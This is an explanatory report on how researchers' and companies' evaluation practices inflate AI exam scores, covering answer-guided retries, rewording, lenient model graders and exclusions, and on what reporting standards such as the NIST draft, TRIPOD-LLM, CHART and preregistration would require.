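Here Q is the question, W the words added to it, f the model's answer, S the official solution and g the grade. The best W for a question therefore depends on its solution. A second formula in the paper looks similar but maximizes the average grade over the whole dataset, which means choosing a single W for all questions. Suppose an exam has two questions, and the model solves only the first with one prompt and only the second with another. Either prompt alone scores 50%, but picking the better prompt for each question scores 100%. GPT-4's perfect score on the MIT curriculum came from choosing the prompt separately for each question.

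The Codex preprint *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis* (Drori, Tran and colleagues, January 2022) contradicts itself on whether the problems were rewritten automatically. Its statement of significance credits "novel techniques to automatically rephrase problems", and its list of contributions says that Codex solves the problems automatically, in seconds. But the methods section describes rewriting the problems by hand.

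Anyone who read these papers in full could have found these flaws. Readers couldn't have seen other flaws, such as the swapped inputs that Chowdhuri and colleagues found in the code. Outsiders also don't know how many rewrites failed for Codex or how many proofs the gold-medal systems of 2025 wrote, so they can't rule out flaws there, though the missing numbers don't prove that any exist.

The two kinds of flaw need different remedies. Releasing prompts, answers and code exposes hidden flaws, but it does little when the information was already public and only missing from the headlines. For example, ChatGPT's lower rates on the medical exam appeared in the same paper as the higher ones, and the coverage still reported a pass.

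### One exam, four success rates

A hypothetical exam of 100 questions shows how the practices combine. On each attempt, the model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of the 50 easy questions and a 0.1 chance of solving each of the 50 hard ones, so with one attempt and an accurate grader it scores 50% on average. The evaluators then drop ten hard questions. Next they allow up to five attempts per question, using the answer key to decide when to stop. Finally, they replace the key with a grader that accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones.

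| Step | Accepted, easy | Accepted, hard | Questions counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45 | 5 | 100 | 50% |
| Ten hard questions dropped | 45 | 4 | 90 | 54% |
| Up to five answer-guided attempts | 50 | 16.4 | 90 | 74% |
| Grader with 10% false acceptance | 50 | 26.1 | 90 | 85% |

With a sound grader, the chance of solving a hard question within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The lenient grader accepts a single attempt at a hard question with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the chance that it accepts at least one of five is 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65%.

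The model is the same in every row. About 13 of the 76 answers accepted in the last row are wrong. The model also gets fewer right answers with the lenient grader than with the answer key (63 instead of 66), because the lenient grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer and stops the attempts when another one would have produced a right answer.

Separately, dropping the questions would add 4 points to the original 50%, retrying would add 20 and the lenient grader would add 5. Together they would add almost 35 points, more than the sum of 29, mainly because retrying gives the grader up to five chances to accept a wrong answer on each question. The grader's contribution rises from 5 points with one attempt to 11 with five.

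The 85% depends on several assumptions, some of them much more important than others.

| Changed assumption | Final rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| All questions equally hard (p = 0.5) | 98% |
| Model always solves half the questions and never the rest | 74% |
| Every attempt gives the same answer and the same verdict | 59% |
| Grader accepts anything on 10% of questions and makes no errors on the rest | 76% |
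| False acceptance rate of 5% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate of 33.6% | 97% |
| Ten questions dropped at random | 83% |
| Grader also rejects 10% of right answers | 84% |
| A hint raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 on hard questions | 96% |

How much retrying raises the reported success rate depends most on whether the attempts differ. If the model keeps giving the same answer and the grader keeps giving the same verdict, retrying adds nothing. The second most important factor is how much difficulty varies between questions. A model with a 50% chance on every question will solve nearly all of them within five independent attempts. If a model never solves the hard questions, its answers to them can be marked correct only when the grader makes a mistake.

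False rejections have little effect on the success rate when the model can retry. With a single attempt on each of the 100 questions, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones leaves a 50% success rate unchanged, because the two errors cancel. With five attempts they no longer cancel, because the model can try again after a false rejection, but a false acceptance ends the attempts and counts as a success.

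The effect of rewriting depends on what the new wording reveals, so it has no formula of its own. The increase from 0.1 to 0.3 in the last row is only an illustration. A prompt that sets out the whole solution, like the one for the Codex spring question, could bring p close to 1.

### What eight prompts add on real courses

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, measured the effect of allowing several attempts at real university questions. They collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and had GPT-4 answer each one with eight prompting methods.

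| How GPT-4's answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 55.9% |
| Question with a request to reason first | 65.1% |
| Most common of the eight answers | 65.8% |
| At least one of the eight correct | 85.1% |

A user who knows nothing about the subject can choose the most common answer from several attempts, but this scores less than one point higher than asking GPT-4 to reason first. Someone who can always recognize the right answer gains 20 points. Nearly all the benefit of the extra attempts therefore depends on being able to pick the right answer, which anyone with an answer key can do.

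Some of the 85.1% is also due to luck. Multiple-choice questions made up 62% of the set, and if each had four options, random guessing would find the right answer at least once in eight tries on 90% of them. Luck helps GPT-4 less than that because its eight answers are not independent guesses, but the paper's total doesn't separate luck from knowledge.

Differences of this size can decide whether a model passes. When its most common answer to each question was graded, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses, at least 60% in 68%, and at least 70% in 38%. Ten extra points from retries or lenient grading would therefore change whether it passes many of the courses.

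### Does the wording matter by itself?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) derive an upper limit on how far the log probability of a model's next word can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. They find the limit too high to rule out large changes, but it doesn't show whether such changes occur, so measurements are also needed.

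In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of the instructions and traced much of the variation in results to rigid scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The scoring program compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, without using its written reply, and these probabilities shift when, say, the options are numbered instead of lettered. When another language model checked the replies against the answer key, the standard deviation across the 12 wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

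Better software can achieve the same thing. On MATH, the competition problems that also appear in the Codex study, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The resulting scores were about as stable as those from the model grader.

An average can stay stable while many individual answers change. People checked the answers to all 12 wordings of 50 sampled questions per dataset. GPT-4.1-mini's answers were all right or all wrong on 68% of the MATH questions, compared with 52% for Gemma 2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The models ran without random sampling, so the wording must account for nearly all of these changes.

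This leaves a lot of room to raise a score by choosing the wording for each question. On the 32% of MATH questions with mixed results, between 1 and 11 of the 12 wordings gave the right answer. Someone who used the answer key to pick a successful wording for each question would score between 3 and 29 points above the average wording. For GPQA the range is 4 to 44 points. Hua and colleagues are probably right that a sensible fixed prompt gives a reliable score, but their data also show why a score is unreliable when questions are rewritten until the answer comes out right.

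It is also hard to know in advance which wording will work. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a collection of slight rewordings that can change whether a model answers correctly, and finds that existing methods predict their effects poorly. The Codex group got around this difficulty by trying a wording and looking at the result.

Instructions about the form of the answer can have an even larger effect. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) limited a small Qwen model to 32 tokens (word fragments) per answer. When the instruction allowed the model to continue its derivation, none of its 390 replies contained a valid final answer, so a program that scored them would have reported 0% regardless of the model's mathematical ability. When the instruction was to submit a single line, all 390 replies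 had the right format, though not necessarily the right answer. A longer limit would have made the contrast much smaller.

Huang and Liu also measured how much different kinds of help add to a second attempt, using 198 problems on which the model had run out of space before answering.

| What the model received on the second attempt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question only | 9% |
| Question and its own unfinished draft | 34% |
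| Question and a list of possible answers | 46% |
| All three | 60% |

A report of another attempt therefore means little unless it describes what the model was given with it. The rule for allowing another attempt is fair in this experiment, because anyone can see that an answer is missing without knowing the correct one. But Huang and Liu built the list of possible answers from the official answer and some wrong ones, which turns an open question into multiple choice.

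### How often model graders are wrong

A language model that has the answer key can grade short answers very accurately. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a small open OpenAI model on 114 answers constructed from MATH problems, including exact copies of the key, different notations, wrong answers and empty ones. The grader made one mistake, accepting an empty answer. Only six of the answers were near misses (whole numbers off by one), so the test doesn't rule out errors on the plausible wrong answers that real models produce.

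Another model grader in the survey *Checking the Checkers*, the one with the 33.6% false acceptance rate used above, also rejected 16.2% of right answers, again on problems from MATH. Error rates from one grader, or from artificial answers, can't replace checking the grader and answers in question.

Graders can also accept answers with no content. The survey cites experiments in which Llama-3-70B accepted replies consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time. Ordinary exam answers aren't designed to deceive a grader, but a program that retries until the grader accepts an answer will keep that answer even if it is wrong. Adding more graders may help less than expected. In one study the survey covers, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

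GPT-4's bias as a grader varied greatly with the setting. Its grades were far too high on the MIT curriculum, but when Borges and colleagues used it to grade open answers on a four-step scale, its grades were on average only about 2.75% higher than those of human markers on a shared sample. The questions and instructions differed, so the comparison between the two cases is loose, but Borges and colleagues knew the size of their grader's bias because they had measured it.

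Essays have no short answer key, and even good graders give marks that differ noticeably from an expert's. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five models with expert markers on 235 school essays. With the original marking guide as the prompt, the models were off by an average of 12% to 14% of the scale, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 marks on a scale from 1 to 6. Three administrative assistants who marked 47 of the essays were off by 16%.

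On the bar exam, a shift of less than a third of a mark would have lowered the rank of GPT-4's essays considerably. If a grader consistently marks too high or too low, its errors don't cancel over several essays as random errors partly do. The average distance from the expert mark doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes. The size of the error also depends on the grader's prompt. GPT-4o's error in grading the essays rose from 12% to 33% when Dev and colleagues replaced the simple prompt with one that a program had optimized on artificial examples.

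### When a best-case figure is fair

Borges and colleagues had a good reason to report the 85.1%. They wanted to know how vulnerable university courses are to cheating, and a student may recognize a right answer without being able to produce it. They call the figure "maximum performance" and give the 65.8% in the same sentence of the abstract, so a reader can tell which user each number applies to.

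Rewriting a prompt and retrying are legitimate ways to test whether a model can solve a problem. A first attempt may fail because the prompt was clumsy, and a later success can show that the model has the ability. This argument weakens when the new wording supplies the method, because the person who wrote it is then partly responsible for the success. It also fails if blind guessing would succeed nearly as often under the same rules.

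A score reported as "at best" also has no natural limit on the number of attempts, so it is meaningless unless that number is given. On the invented exam, with all 100 questions and a sound grader, fifty attempts would bring the model's score to 99.7%.

Comparisons need equal effort on both sides. If two copies of the same model took the invented exam, one with a single attempt and the other with five, the second could appear 20 points better. The January preprint on Codex makes this kind of comparison. It reports that the success rate on MATH rose from between 6.9% and 8.8% with earlier methods to 100%, but describes no interactive prompting for those methods. Most of the improvement was real, since Codex later solved 72% of a MATH sample without worked examples or retries. The remaining 28 points came from further attempts and help, and could count as an advantage only if the group had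 put the same effort into rewording the questions for the older models.

The same holds for comparisons with people. The scores of students who sit an exam once should be compared with a model's single-attempt rate. If the model gets retries, the students should get them too.

### Strict scoring makes mistakes too

Defenders of generous marking can correctly point out that automatic checkers reject many right answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 2,990 official answers from existing question sets and 2,000 artificial ones in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end. Any rejection is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge it. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same software in different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. In the default setting,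 spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the errors.

These percentages don't translate directly into lost exam points, because models produce some variants more often than others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that, on real answers to four sets of mathematics questions, one rule-based checker accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5% to 14% of the right ones. At a 14% rejection rate, a true success rate of 80% would appear as about 69%.

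The problem is worse outside mathematics, where answers may be lists or phrases. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, since model graders tend to accept too much, but such errors are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

More flexible marking is therefore often justified, but the amount of flexibility can change the score. *Theoria* (2026) tests a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. Of the 105 answers it certified, 96 (91.4%) matched the key. All 105 count as correct if a marker also credits answers that are defensible but follow a different convention or reading of the question. Some of the other nine may well deserve credit, but this second review could only raise the score because it covered only the answers that didn't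 match the key.

A fair correction applies the new rule to every answer, including those the old rule accepted. One of Xin's four checkers allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for rounded decimals. But with whole numbers, it accepts answers that are off by one only when the key is at least 10,000, so 10,001 passes if the key is 10,000. Someone who reviewed only the rejected answers would miss that mistake.

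## What disclosure standards ask for

Several organizations publish lists of what a study of a language model should report. None of the main lists is specific to exams, and most are voluntary. The most detailed ones date from 2025 and 2026, so the Codex, bar exam and medical exam studies came too early to follow them. Checking those studies against the lists shows which problems the lists would catch today.

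### Who issued them and whom they bind

On January 30, 2026, the US agency NIST released AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to benchmark tests that run and score automatically. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says the guide is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. The updates NIST listed in early December 2026 did not include a final version.

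The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its own guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing question sets. It covers tests in which no person judges the individual answers, such as GPT-4's test on the MIT curriculum and the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. It does not cover the bar exam essays or the medical exam answers that physicians judged.

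*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 items with 50 subitems for medical studies to report. Some apply to every study and others only to certain designs. A study of a licensing exam would presumably count as an ordinary evaluation, which has fewer items to report than a test inside a hospital's daily work.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is narrower. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) applies to studies of chatbots that summarize clinical evidence or give health advice. Answering an exam question is neither, strictly speaking, but researchers could still follow most of the 39 subitems when reporting an exam study.

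Medical reporting guidelines bind authors only when a journal requires them. Gallifant and colleagues note that journals often include the original TRIPOD guideline, for prediction models, in their instructions to authors. Six journals published CHART simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of guidelines for health research, but that doesn't mean all six require it.

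NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has rejected papers submitted without a completed *Paper Checklist*. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Another concerns error bars and statistical significance. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why.

Companies face few rules of this kind for exam scores. STREAM, a 2025 standard for the evaluations in AI companies' model reports, covers tests of chemical and biological risk. The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but that requirement is in the code's safety and security chapter, and signing is voluntary. None of these standards binds a company that announces an olympiad medal on its website.

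### Prompts, attempts, exclusions and graders

| Topic | Network guidance | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every change, the reason for it and its effect | How the authors designed and selected prompts, and with what data | How the authors developed prompts, how many there were and who wrote them |
| Attempts | Number of trials and how they combine into a score | Consistency of outputs, where relevant | Chat sessions, follow-up prompts, repeat queries and discrepancies |
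| Exclusions | Which questions the test includes | Reasons for omitting any data | Number of valid, missing and invalid responses |
| Graders | A check of model graders against people | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | Number of evaluators, including patients and automatic graders |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | A discussion under limitations | Items on sample size and data analysis |

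The Network has the strictest guidance on prompts. It asks evaluators to list the settings they tried and discarded, and to adjust prompts on different questions from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the set for adjusting the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final test. Requiring separate questions rules out most of the rewriting in the Codex study, because a prompt that explains Hooke's law for one spring question is useless on other questions.

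The rules on attempts are weaker. TRIPOD-LLM has no item on how many times researchers asked each question. CHART's diagram has spaces for the counts, but a count doesn't show whether someone used the answer key to decide when to stop. The Network comes closest to requiring this information, because evaluators have to give a reason for each change to a prompt. But evaluators who repeat the same prompt until the answer is right haven't changed it, so they wouldn't have to give a reason.

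TRIPOD-LLM requires studies to explain why they omitted data, but they must report the number of items at each stage only if they use patient records. An exam study could therefore mention that it left out questions with images but not report how many, as happened with Codex.

TRIPOD-LLM has fairly demanding disclosure requirements about human graders, but its checklist doesn't mention blinding. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, usefully adds that evaluators should publish the prompt and version of any model used as a grader and disclose their relationship with the developer. The second requirement would apply to OpenAI's olympiad proofs, since the company chose who marked its model's work.

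### What a confidence interval covers

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The Canadian post recommends one for almost every evaluation, and ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST draft also calls for intervals or standard errors. For a success rate r on n questions, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

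For 83 correct answers out of 100, it gives 74% to 89%, the same range as in ISED's example. The more familiar formula, r ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n), gives 76% to 90%. The familiar formula fails for perfect scores because its margin of error shrinks to zero.

A confidence interval reflects only chance variation in which questions came up and how the model answered them. GPT-4's reported 288 out of 288 on the MIT curriculum has a Wilson interval of 98.7% to 100%, yet people later judged only about 58% of a sample of first answers correct. The interval is calculated from the grader's verdicts, so a lenient grader or a leaked solution shifts the whole interval without making it wider.

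The margin of error also depends on whether the claim is about this exam or about similar questions. For the 100 questions of the hypothetical exam, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1, the margin is about 6 percentage points with one attempt per question and 3 points with four. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a large pool with the same mix, and the claim is about the whole pool, the margins are about 10 and 8 points. Even unlimited attempts would leave a margin of about 8 points, because the model would still be untested on the rest of the pool. NIST recommends statistical models that separate the variation between questions from the variation between attempts, and has demonstrated them on data from 22 AI models.

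Dividing the questions as the Network suggests widens the intervals. Codex solved about 71% of 175 course questions without worked examples or retries, which gives an interval of 64% to 77%. If the group had kept only a quarter of the questions for the final test and Codex had solved 31 of those 44, the interval would have been 56% to 82%. A better approach would be to adjust the prompts on old exams and keep the whole new exam for the test.

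Bean and colleagues recommend statistical methods for comparing models. Relying on whether two models' intervals overlap can be misleading. Suppose one model solves 83 of 100 questions and another solves the same 83 plus seven more. Their intervals, 74% to 89% and 83% to 94%, overlap. But if the two models were equally good, each of the seven differences would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance that all seven favored the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the second model is better. Readers need the results for each question to make this calculation, but few headline scores are published with them.

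### What authors reported before the guidelines

Before writing CHART, its developers reviewed how well researchers described their tests of health advice from chatbots. They searched three databases on October 27, 2023, screened 7,752 studies and found 137 that evaluated such advice. Fewer than 40% reported the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Few explained how they had developed their prompts, and the raw prompts and outputs were seldom available.

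These figures describe reporting in the first year after ChatGPT's release, before CHART existed, so they can't show whether authors comply with it. They also come from studies of health advice, and reporting in medical exam studies could be better or worse. Unlike health advice, an exam comes with an official key and a fixed number of questions. Repeating the review on studies published after August 2025 would show whether reporting has improved.

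The evidence from pilot testing is also limited. Groups of five researchers applied the draft checklist to ten published studies, and the CHART Collaborative reports positive feedback on its length and content. This suggests that people can use the checklist, but it doesn't show whether they would fill it in properly for their own studies, when an honest answer might be embarrassing.

### The earlier cases under today's standards

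The table below matches each problem from the earlier cases with the most relevant requirement, even where the standard would not formally have applied.

| Problem | Most relevant requirement | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex questions reworded until solved | Network: record every prompt change | Yes |
| GPT-4 graded its own MIT answers without a human check | Network: compare model graders with people | Yes |
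| Worked examples identical to the test question | Network: read the model's inputs and outputs | Probably |
| No permission to use MIT course materials | CHART: state whether permission was obtained | Yes |
| Bar exam markers without training or a rubric | TRIPOD-LLM: assessors' qualifications and instructions | Yes |
| Bar exam markers knew that GPT-4 wrote the essays | None in TRIPOD-LLM | No |
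| Percentile based on February candidates | TRIPOD-LLM: how the authors compared the model with people | Only to readers who know who sits in February |
| Image questions apparently left in the medical exam results | CHART: counts of prompts and responses | Probably |
| Medical exam abstract without the lower rates | NeurIPS: claims match results | Yes |
| Unknown number of olympiad proofs | Network: number of trials and choice of answer | Yes, if the company followed it |
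| Failed research problems left off the list | No clear requirement | No |

The MIT curriculum paper shows the limits of disclosure. Zhang and colleagues described their retry procedure and published the code, so they already met much of what the standards require on prompts and attempts. They could have added a complete log and still reported 100%. The Network's rule on model graders would have made more difference, because it requires evaluators to do more than describe their methods.

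The withdrawal notice for the MIT paper mentions only one fault, the missing permission. CHART's permission item unexpectedly covers that fault, although the item has nothing to do with accuracy.

The disclosure standards are written for tests with a fixed set of questions, so they don't cover lists of solved research problems. A company that chooses its problems as it goes can afterwards define the set as those on which its model made progress.

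### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration closes this gap by having researchers write down their questions, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, usually in a dated public register. The Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations and describes a demanding version in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and even draft reports before they start setting up the model.

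For an exam, the plan would state the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the exclusions and the marking rules. For research problems, it would list every problem the system will try. If OpenAI had registered its roughly 4,000 problems in advance, readers could check whether any failures had been left out when the success rate was calculated.

The medical guidelines require less for exam studies. CHART has an item for a study protocol, while TRIPOD-LLM requires a protocol and registration details only when researchers test a model in a clinical workflow.

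A registered plan can still be flawed. "Retry until the grader accepts" is a clear rule, but registering it would not have made GPT-4's perfect score more accurate. Researchers can also privately test prompts on a published exam and then register the ones that worked. Registering before the exam takes place prevents this and is easy for annual competitions such as the olympiads.

Some issues appear only during the test, such as a question that depends on a missing figure. Authors can then depart from the plan, as long as they report the change and also give the result under the original rules.

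### A minimal record, filled in for Codex

The record below combines the parts of these standards that matter most for an exam score and adds what they leave out. The right-hand columns apply it to the 2022 PNAS version of the Codex study, with its appendix and the January preprint as further evidence.

| Entry | What is known about the Codex study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording of every question | Printed in the appendix | Complete |
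| Final wording | Printed in the appendix | Complete |
| Who changed the wording | People in the group, without names | Partial |
| What they had seen before changing it | The failed output and the right answer, in general; nothing for individual questions | Partial |
| Every attempt, including failures | Only the final programs | Missing |
| Rule for stopping | Stop at a correct answer; at most five worked examples, but no stated limit on rewriting by hand | Partial |
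| Exclusions, with reasons and numbers | Questions with images or proofs; no numbers | Partial |
| Marking scheme | The program must output the correct solution; unclear for plots | Partial |
| Identity of the graders | The authors, without names | Partial |
| Blinding | Not reported | Missing |
| Agreement between graders | Not reported | Missing |
| Single-attempt rate with an interval | About 71%, with an interval of 64% to 77% calculated from the number of questions | Approximate |

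The last entry is approximate because some prompts that the group classed as automatic contained more than standard additions. The interval treats the 175 questions as one random sample, but the group drew 25 from each of seven courses. Accounting for this would make the interval slightly narrower.

The most serious gap is the missing attempts. For the spring question, the record would include the printed text and the final prompt, which names Hooke's law and sets out the integral, but not what Codex did before someone added those hints. If Codex had failed only because it confused inches with feet, a unit conversion would have been enough and the hints made little difference, but if it had kept failing until someone spelled out the integral, that person had solved the physics problem. Either way, the final prompt and the similarity score would be the same, and the question would count as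 solved in the reported 100%.

Asking for a complete history of the prompts is reasonable. Drori and Verma's 2021 linear algebra paper showed all three prompts for one projection question, including the one that failed. A complete record would have done the same for every question that people reworked.

The entry on what people had seen is the most important addition to the existing standards. Correcting an ambiguous question before the model answers it is ordinary editing, but correcting it after a wrong answer may be answer-guided retrying, especially if equally ambiguous questions that the model answered correctly are left unchanged.

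### What the record costs

Logging every attempt takes fairly little work, because a program can save the automatic ones. In the Codex study, even six automatic attempts at each of the 265 questions would have produced only 1,590 short programs. People intervened on about 50 questions, and for those they would have had to save each prompt and write a line on why they changed it. Marking answers a second time to measure agreement takes longer, but a random sample is often enough.

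The Network leaves open what evaluators with little money or time should prioritize. For an exam, the obvious choice is the model's first answer to every question, because the model has to produce it anyway and nobody can calculate the single-attempt rate later without it.

Confidential exams are a bigger obstacle to disclosure, because real licensing questions are secret and some owners don't let researchers publish the ones they license. Even when researchers can publish the questions and answers, developers may train later models on them, so ISED recommends keeping part of a test set private as a control. If a model scores 95% on the public questions and 80% on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

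When the text of exam questions must stay secret, authors can still publish most of the record. They can include a row for each question with the number of attempts, the grades and a description of each change, such as "converted units" or "named the theorem". An exam board or another trusted body can hold the full version. Readers then have to trust whoever inspected it, so the paper should name the inspector.

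When a company retires a closed model, a saved log may be the only evidence left. TRIPOD-LLM requires researchers to report the date they used a closed model, but knowing the date doesn't let anyone rerun a retired one. A repeat test may give different results even while the model is still available. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary somewhat even at temperature 0.

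Authors can also complete a checklist without supplying the information. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed checklist for an article in a medical library journal, has "N/A", for not applicable, next to "Provide a study protocol". Readers can't tell whether the authors had no protocol, had one but didn't publish it, or thought their study didn't need one. TRIPOD-LLM's protocol item is better worded because authors must either say where the protocol is or state that they did not prepare one.

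Editors could check the record by asking for the complete history of ten randomly chosen questions. If a fifth of all the histories were incomplete, a sample of ten would include at least one incomplete history 89% of the time. Authors who had kept the files could send them in a few minutes.
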